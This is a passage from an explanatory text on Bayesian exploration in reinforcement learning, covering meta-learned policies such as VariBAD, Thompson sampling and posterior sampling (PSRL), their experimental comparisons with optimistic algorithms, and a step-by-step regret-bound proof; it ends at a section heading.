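A bonus must also distinguish between what the agent does not know and what is random. An agent that earns a bonus for every wrong prediction will keep returning to a coin toss long after it has learned that the coin is fair. Information gain instead measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the model. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove that bonuses based on information gain fade to zero once the agent knows the environment well enough.

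### Training a policy with memory

BEETLE showed that planning can be done before the agent acts. A neural network can also be trained in advance, without a formula for the value function, because the objective J is an average that can be estimated by simulation. The training program repeatedly draws an MDP from the prior, lets the network act in it for K episodes, and adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. The network must have a memory that lasts from one episode to the next and is cleared for each new MDP, so that its actions can depend on the whole history. The policy with the highest expected total reward under this training is Bayes-optimal. This approach needs only a way to sample from the prior and never computes a posterior.

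The traveller's problem shows how a network can learn to explore through training. A network that always takes the known road earns exactly 1.65 in every simulated run. One that follows the best plan earns 1.725 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The difference reaches twice its standard error after about 440 runs, which a computer can simulate quickly. But when exploration is rewarded only after a long and exact sequence of actions, the network may never complete a successful run by chance, and so may have none to learn from.

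RL² (Duan et al., 2016) trains a recurrent network in this way. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, report that it learned Bayes-optimal behaviour in simple bandit problems, where researchers could compute the optimum for comparison. On simulated robots, it improved a little at first and then hardly at all.

VariBAD, which Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) describe in *VariBAD*, gives the network an explicit belief. It represents each MDP by a short vector m of learned numbers. After every step t, an encoder with memory reads the history and outputs a distribution $q_t(m)$, for example as a mean and a standard deviation for each number. The policy receives the physical state and this distribution, just as a policy in a BAMDP receives a hyper-state. To make $q_t$ meaningful, a decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole run,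 including those after step t. The encoder and decoder learn by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q_t}\big[\log p(\text{whole run}\mid m)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second measures how much two distributions differ, and penalises changing the belief without good reason. Because the decoder must predict the future from the past, the encoder learns what the history implies about places the agent has not visited. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder and can choose an action with one pass through the encoder and the policy.

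Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a small grid with a goal in an unknown cell, over six episodes of 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, and from the second episode on it matches an agent that knows the goal. VariBAD did so from the third episode, and posterior sampling needed all six. On simulated robots with varying target speeds or directions, VariBAD adapted within a single episode.

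Evidence for larger problems is weaker. Hoppmann and Scholz note that nobody has shown VariBAD to be Bayes-optimal on more complex sets of tasks. On a set of robot-arm tasks, its success rate varied between 0.5 and 0.8. Later methods address particular weaknesses. HyperX improves exploration during training when rewards are rare, MELTS groups tasks into clusters, and TrMRL replaces the recurrent network with a transformer. On the robot-arm tasks, VariBAD did better than TrMRL, but TrMRL performed more consistently on tasks that differed from those in training.

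A trained network's beliefs are also hard to inspect. De Vries finds that recurrent networks trained in this way leave uncertainty hidden in their internal activations rather than representing it as a Bayesian would, and develops a method to extract it. The thesis also combines a trained network with planning while the agent acts, because the network's predictions always contain some error, which additional search can reduce. Its sequential Monte Carlo planner tracks how the agent's uncertainty will change as new data arrive, so it explores without a separate bonus.

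## How does posterior sampling explore?

In posterior sampling, the agent draws one MDP at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that MDP for an episode, and then draws again. Unlike the methods in the last section, posterior sampling does not try to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. The agent never calculates the value of an observation, but it still explores because the draws differ from one episode to the next as long as its beliefs are uncertain.

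### From medical trials to MDPs

Posterior sampling is older than reinforcement learning. In *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, Thompson (1933) showed how to compare two treatments from small samples, so that researchers could use early results to plan later trials. Under the allocation rule that grew out of this work, the next patient's chance of getting each treatment equals the probability that the treatment is the better one.

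Suppose a doctor starts with flat priors on the cure rates of treatments A and B. She has given A to one patient, who recovered, and B to nobody. Her belief about A is now Beta(2, 1), and her belief about B is still Beta(1, 1). The probability that A has the higher cure rate is 2/3, so posterior sampling gives the next patient A with probability 2/3. She can do this without calculating the probability, by drawing one cure rate from each belief and using the treatment with the higher draw.

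Statisticians now call this rule Thompson sampling. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) reports that academics largely ignored it for decades, although several people rediscovered it independently. Interest returned after two articles, from 2010 and 2011, showed that it performed well in practice. The tutorial lists Microsoft, Google and Netflix among the companies that have used it.

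*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) applied the idea to MDPs. Strens used the posterior over models from Dearden and colleagues, but he kept one sampled MDP for a whole trial, whereas they redrew theirs as often as possible. He called the method Bayesian dynamic programming. In 2013, Osband and colleagues proved the first bound on its regret and renamed it posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). They changed the name because the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy.

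### What happens in one episode

PSRL repeats four steps:

1. Draw an MDP from the posterior. With Dirichlet and Gaussian beliefs, this means drawing every row and every mean reward separately.
2. Solve the drawn MDP by backward induction, as if its numbers were the true ones.
3. Follow the resulting policy for all H steps of the episode.
4. Add the observed transitions and rewards to the posterior.

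A draw of the row with parameters (13/3, 4/3, 1/3) can lead the agent to explore. The agent has tried this state-action pair five times without reaching state 3. Suppose again that the three next states are worth 1, 2 and 10. A draw of (0.80, 0.18, 0.02) gives an expected next value of 1.36, while a draw of (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) gives 3.05. About 7% of draws give state 3 a probability above 0.2. In those episodes the action's expected next value is high, and the agent takes the action unless another looks better in the drawn MDP. If state 3 is almost unreachable, further visits raise the other two counters and such draws become rare.

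Each episode takes little computation. With 100 states, 10 actions and a horizon of 50, the agent draws 100,000 gamma-distributed numbers and 1,000 mean rewards, solves the sampled MDP once, and then only looks up actions. The amount of work per episode does not depend on how many episodes have passed or how many remain.

Planning in the BAMDP takes far more computation than PSRL, because the number of reachable beliefs grows so quickly with the number of steps. With five states and two actions, exact BAMDP planning is already impractical beyond a few steps, whereas PSRL draws 50 gamma-distributed numbers and, with a horizon of 20, needs about a thousand multiplications. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) attribute the difference to PSRL solving a single ordinary MDP each time, whereas Bayes-adaptive planners search through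 possible future beliefs. However, step 2 leaves out everything the agent might learn later. The drawn MDP is treated as fully known, so the policy never takes an action in order to gain information.

### Choosing a policy as often as it is likely to be best

At the fork, solving the drawn MDP only means checking whether the drawn p is above 0.55, in which case the traveller takes the unknown road. Before her first journey, she draws p from the flat prior, so she takes that road with probability 0.45. After one good trip on it, her belief is (2, 1) and the probability rises to 1 − 0.55² = 0.6975. After one bad trip instead, it falls to 0.45² = 0.2025. The last three rows give the probabilities after two trips on the unknown road.

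| Belief | Estimate of p | Chance of taking the unknown road |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| (2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.6975 |
| (1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.2025 |
| (3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.834 |
| (2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| (1, 3) | 0.25 | 0.091 |

Each number in the last column is also the posterior probability that the unknown road is the better one. In any MDP, PSRL likewise chooses each policy with the posterior probability that it is optimal. Given the history, the true MDP and the sampled MDP both follow the posterior distribution. Since the optimal policy depends only on the MDP, the optimal policies for the two also have the same distribution.

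A traveller who follows this rule can't get stuck on the known road the way a traveller who acts on the posterior mean does. On average, she first tries the unknown road on about her second journey, and the chance that she still hasn't tried it after ten is about one in 400. If the unknown road is bad, she gradually stops using it. After 30 trips on it, nine of them good, the chance that she takes it on her next journey is well under 1%. Unlike the Bayes-optimal traveller, however, she ignores how many journeys are left. At belief (1, 1) she takes the unknown road with probability 0.45 even on her last journey, when she can no longer use what she learns.

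Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of drawing an outcome instead of a probability. If the traveller drew "good town" or "bad town", she would take the unknown road half the time at belief (1, 1), which is close to the right frequency. But if ten thousand trips had shown that p is almost exactly 0.5, she would still take the unknown road half the time, although the known road is then almost certainly better. If she drew p instead, the draw would practically never exceed 0.55.

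The tutorial has a second example, with three actions, that shows where the exploration goes. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A common alternative, called ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action otherwise. It would try the second action as often as the third, although a thousand tries have all but ruled the second one out. (The tutorial also gives the belief about the third action as (4, 6). That does not match five tries, and would lower its probability to 0.10.)

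### Why the agent keeps one draw for a whole episode

In a bandit, each choice is a complete episode, so the agent can draw a new sample from the posterior every time. In an MDP, a reward may be many steps away, and the agent learns about it only by taking the right sequence of actions.

The standard example is a chain of N states in which only an agent that goes right N times in a row earns a reward. An agent that chooses left or right at random does this with probability 1/2^N, so it needs about 2^N episodes to see the reward once. That is about a thousand episodes for N = 10 and about 10^15 for N = 50.

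Belomestny and colleagues show that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action without a model, behaves this way. Their chain has S states and episodes of S − 1 steps. A move to the right succeeds with probability 1 − 1/S, and only the last state gives a reward. Q-learning starts with every estimate at zero. Until the agent first reaches the last state, it observes only rewards of zero, so its estimates all stay equal and it breaks the ties at random. With 20 states, it needs about 1.4 million episodes on average to get there, while an agent that always went right would need fewer than three.

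PSRL avoids this because a drawn MDP can contain a reward that the agent has never seen, and the agent heads for that reward when it follows the policy for that MDP. This works only if the agent keeps the draw. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from each end. It knows that one end gives a reward of 1 for every step spent there, and it considers both ends equally likely. With one draw per episode, it picks an end, walks straight to it and learns which end has the reward in ten steps. If it draws again at every step, it turns around about half the time. It learns nothing new on the way, so it wanders at random and takes 100 steps on average to reach an end, if the episode is long enough.

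Strens compared keeping one sampled model for several steps to the way people follow a coherent course of action to test one hypothesis before they form another. He pointed out that the agent can explore consistently only for as long as it keeps the same sample. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, add that some earlier comparisons underrated the method because they tested a version that draws a new sample at every step.

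Keeping the same draw for a whole episode also has a drawback. Suppose the drawn MDP contains an open bridge, but the agent finds it closed. The agent may keep trying to cross until the episode ends, because its observations don't change its policy before then.

### Strens's experiments

Strens tested the method on three problems that also appear in the last two sections: the five-state chain, the two loops and the maze with flags. In the chain and the loops, the agent drew a new MDP each time it returned to the start. In the maze, where it might never return, it also drew one every 24 steps. The table gives the total reward in the first and eighth phases of learning, averaged over 256 runs, or 16 for the maze. A phase lasted 1,000 steps in the chain and the loops and 20,000 in the maze.

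| Method | Chain, phase 1 | Chain, phase 8 | Loops, phase 1 | Loops, phase 8 | Maze, phase 1 | Maze, phase 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 3,643 | 377 | 399.5 | 750 | 1,864 |
| Estimated MDP, with extra tries of neglected actions | 2,855 | 3,635 | 314 | 394 | 1,508 | 1,856 |
| Q-learning with occasional random actions | 1,594 | 1,602 | 337 | 399.4 | 655 | 1,147 |

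The optimal reward per phase is 3,677 in the chain and 400 in the loops, and Strens put it between 1,860 and 1,900 in the maze. Posterior sampling came close to the optimum in all three tasks by the eighth phase. Q-learning settled at less than half of the optimum in the chain.

In the first 20,000 steps of the maze, posterior sampling earned half as much as the simple heuristic in the second row. This is probably because the maze has 264 states, so almost every early draw contains some untried action that looks better than what the agent has already found, and the agent keeps exploring instead of collecting flags. By the eighth phase, posterior sampling was earning slightly more than the heuristic.

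In the first phase of the same problems, Kolter and Ng's bonus method earned more than Strens's agent in the chain and the loops, and BAMCP earned more in the maze, but the comparison is rough because the priors differed. BAMCP planned before every step, while Strens's agent sampled and solved a new MDP only about once every 24 steps. Strens reduced the computation further by starting each solution from the values of the most likely MDP, which are usually close to those of the sampled MDP.

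### PSRL against an optimistic algorithm

Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010. UCRL2 builds a set of MDPs that are plausible given the data, finds the MDP and policy in this set with the highest value, and follows that policy. The agent then either earns that value or collects data that shrinks the set.

The main test was RiverSwim, a row of six states representing a river. The agent starts at the left end. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds and earns a small reward at the left end. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the right end is much larger. An agent that settles for the small reward never finds the large one. The second test used random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, drawn from PSRL's own prior. Each result is the total regret over 10,000 steps, averaged over 20 runs.

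| Problem | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, episodes of 20 steps | 68.8 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random MDPs, episodes of 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

Without resets, PSRL drew a new MDP whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair had doubled, a rule borrowed from UCRL2.

In episodic RiverSwim, PSRL's regret was about 18 times smaller, although its prior did not describe a river. The prior's high starting estimate for untried actions may have helped by giving the agent a reason to try everything at least once.

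The random MDPs are weaker evidence. Osband and colleagues gave PSRL, but not UCRL2, the exact distribution from which they drew the MDPs. UCRL2 was also designed for mean rewards between 0 and 1, which would limit regret to 1 per step, or 10,000 in total. Its regret was almost six times that, so the Gaussian prior must have produced mean rewards outside this range.

### Why optimism explored more than it needed to

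Osband and Van Roy attributed the gap to how optimistic algorithms combine uncertain estimates. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to 100 towns, and the agent's uncertainty about each town's reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. An algorithm that adds two standard deviations to every town's estimate overestimates the average by 0.2. In a posterior sample, some towns' rewards come out too high and others too low, so the average is off by only about 0.01, which is the agent's true uncertainty about the action. The optimistic agent therefore keeps returning to the action long after it has learned what the action is worth.

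One test of this used a problem with no decisions, in which the agent moves at random to one of 2N states and receives a fixed reward there. After 1,000 episodes, UCRL2's values were far too high when there were many states, even when it was given every transition probability. PSRL's values stayed close to the truth.

An experiment by Russo and colleagues shows the same effect in a bandit, and also its limits. A program recommends a list of items and earns a reward if the user clicks on one. With lists of 100 out of 1,000 items, regret over 20,000 rounds was 72 for Thompson sampling and 1,223 for a standard optimistic rule. Tuning the amount of optimism to the problem reduced the optimistic rule's regret to 115. With lists of 10 out of 50 items, the tuned rule had lower regret than Thompson sampling, 160 compared with 183. So part of the gap in such comparisons comes from the cautious default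 settings of optimistic algorithms, and tuning can close it on small problems. However, tuning requires many trial runs on the problem itself, and an agent that has to learn while it acts does not have them.

### The chain experiments of 2017

Osband and Van Roy then measured how learning time grows with the size of the problem. They used chains in which the number of states and the horizon both equal N, and only the policy that goes right at every step has a positive expected reward. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds on chains from N = 2 to N = 100, for up to ten million episodes. They defined learning time as the number of episodes until the average regret per episode fell to 0.1.

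The experiments included PSRL, UCRL2 and a variant called Gaussian PSRL. The variant plans in the estimated MDP rather than a sampled one, and adds normally distributed noise to the value of each action at each step. After n visits, the noise has a standard deviation of about H/√n. It is at least as spread out as the true posterior, so Gaussian PSRL explores more than PSRL does.

The learning times grew roughly as N³ for PSRL, N⁴ for Gaussian PSRL and N⁵ for UCRL2. Doubling the chain length N therefore multiplied the number of episodes needed by about 8 for PSRL and 32 for UCRL2. These rates match those Osband and Van Roy had derived from regret bounds, one of which was still a conjecture. Every run of PSRL and Gaussian PSRL found the optimal policy, even at N = 100, where random actions would need about 10³⁰ episodes.

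The researchers also varied the design to see what the result depended on:

- They made UCRL2's plausible sets up to 100 times narrower. This sometimes sped up learning, but did not change how learning time grew with N, and with the narrowest sets some runs never found the reward.
- They drew several MDPs per episode and let the agent plan with the highest value among them, an option that Strens had suggested. It performed almost the same as a single draw and took more computation.
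- They changed PSRL's prior on a chain of ten states. The results barely changed over several orders of magnitude, except that some runs failed when the agent assumed very little noise in the rewards and so became certain about them too quickly.

Osband and Van Roy chose the chain because it is hard to explore. It was not a typical draw from PSRL's prior, which treated all rows as equally likely, so the result does not depend on a prior that happens to be right. But the chain is one family of problems, and the people who ran the tests were also the method's main advocates. Ma and Lee's DeepSea experiments, described in the last section, are a useful check. Posterior sampling did much less well there, on a problem where the number of states grows as N² instead of N.

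## Why is the regret of posterior sampling bounded?

Experiments can only test PSRL in particular environments. In 2013 Osband and colleagues proved a limit on its regret averaged over the prior. They assumed that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the true MDP M is a random draw from the agent's prior f, and that the agent samples exactly from its posterior. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim f}\big[\text{Regret}(M,\text{PSRL})\big]=O\Big(HS\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}\Big).$$

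The O means "at most a constant times". The logarithm grows very slowly, so the bound on regret grows roughly as √T, and the bound on regret per step falls roughly as 1/√T. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore roughly halves the bound on regret per step. The proof has five parts, and none of them requires a formula for the posterior.

### Two draws from the same distribution

At the start of episode k, the posterior is the distribution of the true MDP M given the history so far, which we write as $\mathcal{F}_k$. PSRL draws its own MDP, $M_k$, from this posterior, so M and $M_k$ have the same distribution given the history. It follows that for any function g that assigns a number to each MDP,

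$$\mathbb{E}[g(M)\mid\mathcal{F}_k]=\mathbb{E}[g(M_k)\mid\mathcal{F}_k].$$

The function g may depend on the history. In the last section, the same fact explained why PSRL chooses each policy with its posterior probability of being optimal.

The lemma concerns only averages, so the two MDPs need not resemble each other. The traveller may draw p = 0.9 when the true p is 0.2. Before her first journey, for example, the value of the fork, max(p, 0.55), averages 0.65125 whether we compute it from the true p or the drawn one.

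### Predicted reward and earned reward

Let $\pi_k$ be the optimal policy for $M_k$, which the agent follows in episode k. The regret of that episode is

$$\Delta_k=V^*_M-V^{\pi_k}_M,$$

where $V^{\pi}_M$ is the value of policy π in M. This is hard to bound directly because $V^*_M$ depends on the optimal policy for M, which the agent doesn't know and may never have tried. We can get around this by adding and subtracting the best value in the sampled MDP. Since $\pi_k$ is optimal there, that value is also $V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}$:

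$$\Delta_k=\big[V^*_M-V^*_{M_k}\big]+\big[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}-V^{\pi_k}_M\big].$$

If we take g to be the best value of an MDP, the lemma implies that the first bracket is zero on average. So the expected regret equals the expected value of the second bracket, which is the chosen policy's average reward in the sampled MDP minus its average reward in the true MDP.

We can check this for the traveller's first journey. With full knowledge she would earn 0.65125 on average. Under posterior sampling she takes the unknown road with probability 0.45, earning 0.5 on average, and otherwise takes the known road and earns 0.55, so her overall average is 0.5275. Her expected regret is therefore 0.12375. The gap between prediction and earnings is zero when she takes the known road. When she takes the unknown road, the drawn p averages 0.775 and the true p averages 0.5, so the expected gap is 0.45 × 0.275,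 which is also 0.12375.

In a single episode, the regret and the gap can differ a lot. If the true p is 0.95 and she draws 0.3, she takes the known road and her regret is 0.40, but the gap is 0 because her prediction of 0.55 is correct. If the true p is 0.2 and she draws 0.9, her regret is 0.35 and the gap is 0.70. The difference between regret and gap in each episode lies between −H and H and averages zero given the past, so the sum of these differences over K episodes has a standard deviation of at most H√K. The total regret and the total gap therefore stay close in most runs, as well as on average.

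The gap is easier to bound than the regret because it involves only the policy that the agent follows. Whenever the prediction for that policy is too high, the agent visits the states where it can discover the error.

### Splitting the gap into one-step errors

The next step traces the gap back to individual rows and rewards. Let r and P be the mean rewards and transition probabilities of the true MDP, and $r_k$ and $P_k$ those of the sampled one. Write $W_h(s)$ for the gap between the two values of $\pi_k$ from state s at step h onward, and a for the action that $\pi_k$ takes there. The Bellman equation gives both values as a reward plus an expected next value. After adding and subtracting $\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V_{M_k,h+1}(s')$, we get

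$$W_h(s)=e_h(s)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,W_{h+1}(s'),$$

$$e_h(s)=r_k(s,a)-r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\big[P_k(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big]V_{M_k,h+1}(s').$$

The one-step error $e_h$ is the error from using the sampled reward and row for one step, if the sampled values were right afterwards. The other term is the average gap at the next state, and we can expand it in the same way. After H rounds nothing is left over, and the gap for the whole episode is

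$$V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}-V^{\pi_k}_M=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_h(s_h)\Big].$$

The average is over the states $s_1,\dots,s_H$ that the agent visits in the true MDP, because the transitions in the second term follow P. (In the derivation by Osband and colleagues, the second term has the wrong sign, which doesn't affect the result.)

Suppose a road has two stretches, and the traveller collects a reward of 1 if she gets through both. The true probabilities of getting through are 0.6 and 0.5, but she has sampled 0.9 and 0.8. Her expected reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the sampled MDP and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 in the true one, a gap of 0.42. The first stretch contributes (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.24 to this gap, because the sampled value of reaching the second stretch is 0.8. The second contributes the remaining 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.18, because she reaches it with probability 0.6. If she rarely reached the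 second stretch, a large error there would add little to the gap.

### How large one error can be

After n visits to a state-action pair, the average of its observed rewards is usually within about 1/√n of the true mean. The transition part of the error takes more work because the sampled values $V_{M_k,h+1}$ depend on the same draw as the sampled rows. Osband and colleagues avoid this complication with a bound that holds for every possible value function at once. Values lie between 0 and H, so

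$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big[P_k(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big]V_{M_k,h+1}(s')\Big|\le H\,\|P_k-P\|_1,$$

where $\|P_k-P\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows.

Both rows should be close to $\hat P$, the observed frequencies of the next states. For the true row we can prove this as follows. Choose any set B of next states. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, the observed frequency of B exceeds its true probability by ε/2 or more with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. The distance $\|\hat P-P\|_1$ is twice the largest such excess over all sets B, and there are $2^S$ sets. Adding up their failure probabilities gives

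$$\Pr\big(\|\hat P-P\|_1\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2^S e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly tighter version of this inequality to analyse UCRL2. If we set the right-hand side to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε, we get the confidence width

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2\,(S\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}},$$

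which is of order √(S/n). With ten states, 1,000 visits and δ = 0.001, the width is 0.17. With 100 states it is 0.39.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent observations, but the agent decides what to visit based on what it has already seen. Goo and Hong handle this by imagining that each row comes with a list of outcomes fixed in advance. The agent's choices determine only when it reads the next entry, so the first n entries are independent for any fixed n. Requiring the bound to hold for every n up to the number of episodes only enlarges the logarithm.

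Let $C_k$ be the set of all MDPs whose rows and mean rewards are within these widths of the observed averages. We can choose δ so that the true MDP lies outside $C_k$ with probability at most 1/K. The history alone determines $C_k$, so we can apply the lemma again, with g(M) equal to 1 if M lies outside $C_k$ and 0 otherwise. This shows that, whatever the shape of the posterior, the sampled MDP lies outside $C_k$ with the same probability as the true one.

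When both MDPs are in the set, each row of $M_k$ is within two widths of the true row, so a one-step error is at most of order H√(S/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. In each episode, the probability that either MDP is outside the set is at most 2/K, and the gap is then at most H, so these cases add at most 2H to the regret over all K episodes.

### Adding up the errors

All that remains is to add up 1/√n over the visits. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N. If the agent visits pair (s,a) a total of $N_{s,a}$ times, then

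$$\sum_{s,a}2\sqrt{N_{s,a}}\le 2\sqrt{SA\sum_{s,a}N_{s,a}}=2\sqrt{SAT}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and its two sides are equal when the agent visits every state–action pair equally often. With 100 pairs and a million steps, the sum is about 20,000 if the visits are spread evenly, but only about 2,000 if they all go to a single pair. An agent that spreads its visits over many pairs therefore has a larger total error than one that keeps returning to a few, and the bound allows for the worst case.

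Multiplying by H√S, the other factors in the one-step error, gives H√S × √(SAT) = HS√(AT), which is the theorem up to logarithms.

The agent samples only at the start of an episode, so it may visit a state-action pair up to H times with a sample based on the old count. For each pair, fewer than 2H visits occur in episodes that start with a count of at most H. Each of these visits adds at most H to the regret, so together they add at most 2H²SA, which does not grow with T. Once the count is above H, it can at most double during an episode, so using the old count increases the sum by a factor of at most √2.

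The bound describes how regret grows, but it is too loose to be much use for small problems. In the episodic RiverSwim test, with 6 states, 2 actions, 20-step episodes and 10,000 total steps, HS√(AT) is about 17,000 even without the constant and the logarithm. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 10,000 in this test, and PSRL's measured regret was 68.8.

The theorem also limits how often regret can be large. Regret is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds ten times its average with probability at most 10%. Osband and colleagues use this argument to show that, for any power α above 1/2, the regret divided by $T^\alpha$ tends to zero in probability.

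### Where the prior matters

The proof uses the prior only in the lemma. The Bellman expansion, Hoeffding's inequality and the sum over visits hold for each MDP separately. The theorem therefore holds even for priors with dependent rows, like the one for the snowy valley, and priors that allow only a short list of MDPs.

The bound is the same for every prior, so it does not show the benefit of a good one. A traveller who is certain from the start that p is 0.95, and is right, has no regret, but the theorem's bound for her is the same as for a traveller with a flat prior.

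The lemma requires the true MDP to be drawn from the agent's prior. Suppose the traveller considers all values of p between 0 and 0.5 equally likely and gives no probability to higher ones. She never draws a p above 0.55, so she always takes the known road. Her prediction of 0.55 is always right, so the gap is always zero. If the true p comes from her prior, her regret is also zero. If the true p is 0.95, she loses 0.40 on every journey although the gap is still zero, so the second step of the proof fails.

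The example also shows that an agent can have low regret without learning the whole MDP. Belomestny and colleagues write that the average of the posterior converges to the true MDP as observations accumulate, but this traveller never learns anything about p, even when her prior is right. She doesn't need to, because the proof only requires accurate predictions for the policies that the agent follows.

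### The same idea in bandits

The lemma comes from work on bandits. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) used it to connect posterior sampling with algorithms that choose the action with the highest upper confidence bound. Let q(a) be the unknown mean reward of action a, A* the best action, and U(a) an upper confidence bound on q(a) that the agent calculates from the history.

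An optimistic agent takes the action Ā with the highest U, so U(Ā) is at least U(A*). Its regret in one round therefore satisfies

$$q(A^*)-q(\bar A)\le\big[U(\bar A)-q(\bar A)\big]+\big[q(A^*)-U(A^*)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how far the bound exceeds the chosen action's true value, and it shrinks as the agent tries that action. The second is positive only if the bound is below the best action's true value, which is rare when U is well chosen.

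Posterior sampling doesn't maximize U. But given the history, its action $A_t$ has the same distribution as A*, and U is a fixed function, so U($A_t$) and U(A*) have the same average. Adding one and subtracting the other changes nothing on average, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(A^*)-q(A_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[U(A_t)-q(A_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[q(A^*)-U(A^*)\big].$$

This equality holds for any function U, even a badly chosen one. The table shows this for the traveller's first journey, with four choices of U for the unknown road and U = 0.55 for the known one. The last column gives the regret of an optimistic traveller who uses the same U to choose her road.

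| U for the unknown road | First term | Second term | Regret, posterior sampling | Regret, optimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.101 (known road) |
| 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.034 | 0.124 | 0.151 (unknown road) |
| 0.9 | 0.180 | −0.056 | 0.124 | 0.151 (unknown road) |
| 1.0 | 0.225 | −0.101 | 0.124 | 0.151 (unknown road) |

The choice of U only changes how we divide up the regret of posterior sampling, whereas the optimistic traveller takes a different road if U is too low. (Her regret on this one journey is then lower, but she learns nothing from it.)

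We are therefore free to choose whichever U gives the best bound. For A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy use the average observed reward plus a term of order √(log T/n) and sum over tries as above. They obtain a Bayesian regret of at most

$$2A+4\sqrt{AT(2+6\log T)}$$

over T rounds, whenever T is larger than A, with no assumption that the actions are independent. With ten actions and a million rounds, this is about 117,000, or 0.12 per round. If the mean reward is a linear function of d known features of the action, the same method gives a bound of order d√T log T, however many actions there are.

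The bandit bound is useless for an MDP if each policy is treated as an action, because there are far too many policies to try one by one. RiverSwim with 20-step episodes has 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, deterministic policies. The proof for MDPs relies on all these policies sharing the same 12 rows, so that an episode under one policy also gives information about many others.

### Why optimistic proofs carry over

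Proofs for optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 use nearly the same steps. UCRL2 follows the policy with the highest value in its confidence set. If the true MDP is in the set, its optimal value is at most this maximum, so the regret is at most the predicted reward minus the earned reward. The rest of the proof splits this gap into one-step errors and adds them up.

An optimistic algorithm replaces the unknown optimal value with a number that is almost certainly at least as large, while posterior sampling replaces it with a number that has the same distribution given the history. The sampled value is therefore as likely to fall short of the true optimal value as to exceed it, and the errors cancel on average.

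Osband and Van Roy turned this similarity into a general theorem. Suppose that an optimistic algorithm has a regret of at most f(S, A, H, T, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ in every MDP, and that the proof follows the steps above. Then for any prior from which the true MDP is drawn,

$$\text{Bayesian regret of PSRL}\le 2f(S,A,H,T,1/T)+2.$$

The factor of two comes from the distance between two MDPs in the confidence set. An optimistic proof bounds the gap between the optimistic value and the earned value. With PSRL, the sampled MDP can be anywhere in the set, so the proof also bounds the gap between the sampled value and the optimistic value. Each gap is at most f. The extra 2 covers the cases where the confidence set misses the sampled MDP or the true one, which have a total probability of at most 2/T and a regret of at most T.

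The condition on the proof is necessary because PSRL and the optimistic algorithm visit different states. A regret bound for the optimistic algorithm does not by itself show how fast the errors shrink along PSRL's path. However, the last step of the proof adds up errors over any possible sequence of visits, so it also applies to PSRL.

Osband and Van Roy list UCRL2, UCFH and MORMAX among the algorithms the theorem covers. It also covers optimistic algorithms that nobody has found yet and ones that would take too much computation to run. If someone proved a better bound for such an algorithm in this way, the bound would also hold for PSRL as it is.

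Goo and Hong point out that the theorem doesn't cover UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that Azar, Osband and Munos published in 2017. UCBVI adds a bonus at each step of the Bellman recursion, so its optimistic values need not be the optimal values of any single MDP in a confidence set. UCBVI has a sharper regret bound than UCRL2, but this bound does not carry over to PSRL, and the sharper bounds for PSRL needed new proofs.

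The theorem also compares proven bounds rather than actual regret. An optimistic algorithm may do much better than its bound, in which case PSRL could have more than twice that algorithm's regret. The optimistic bound holds with high probability in every MDP, while the PSRL bound applies only to regret averaged over the prior.

### Bounds for acting and bounds for proving

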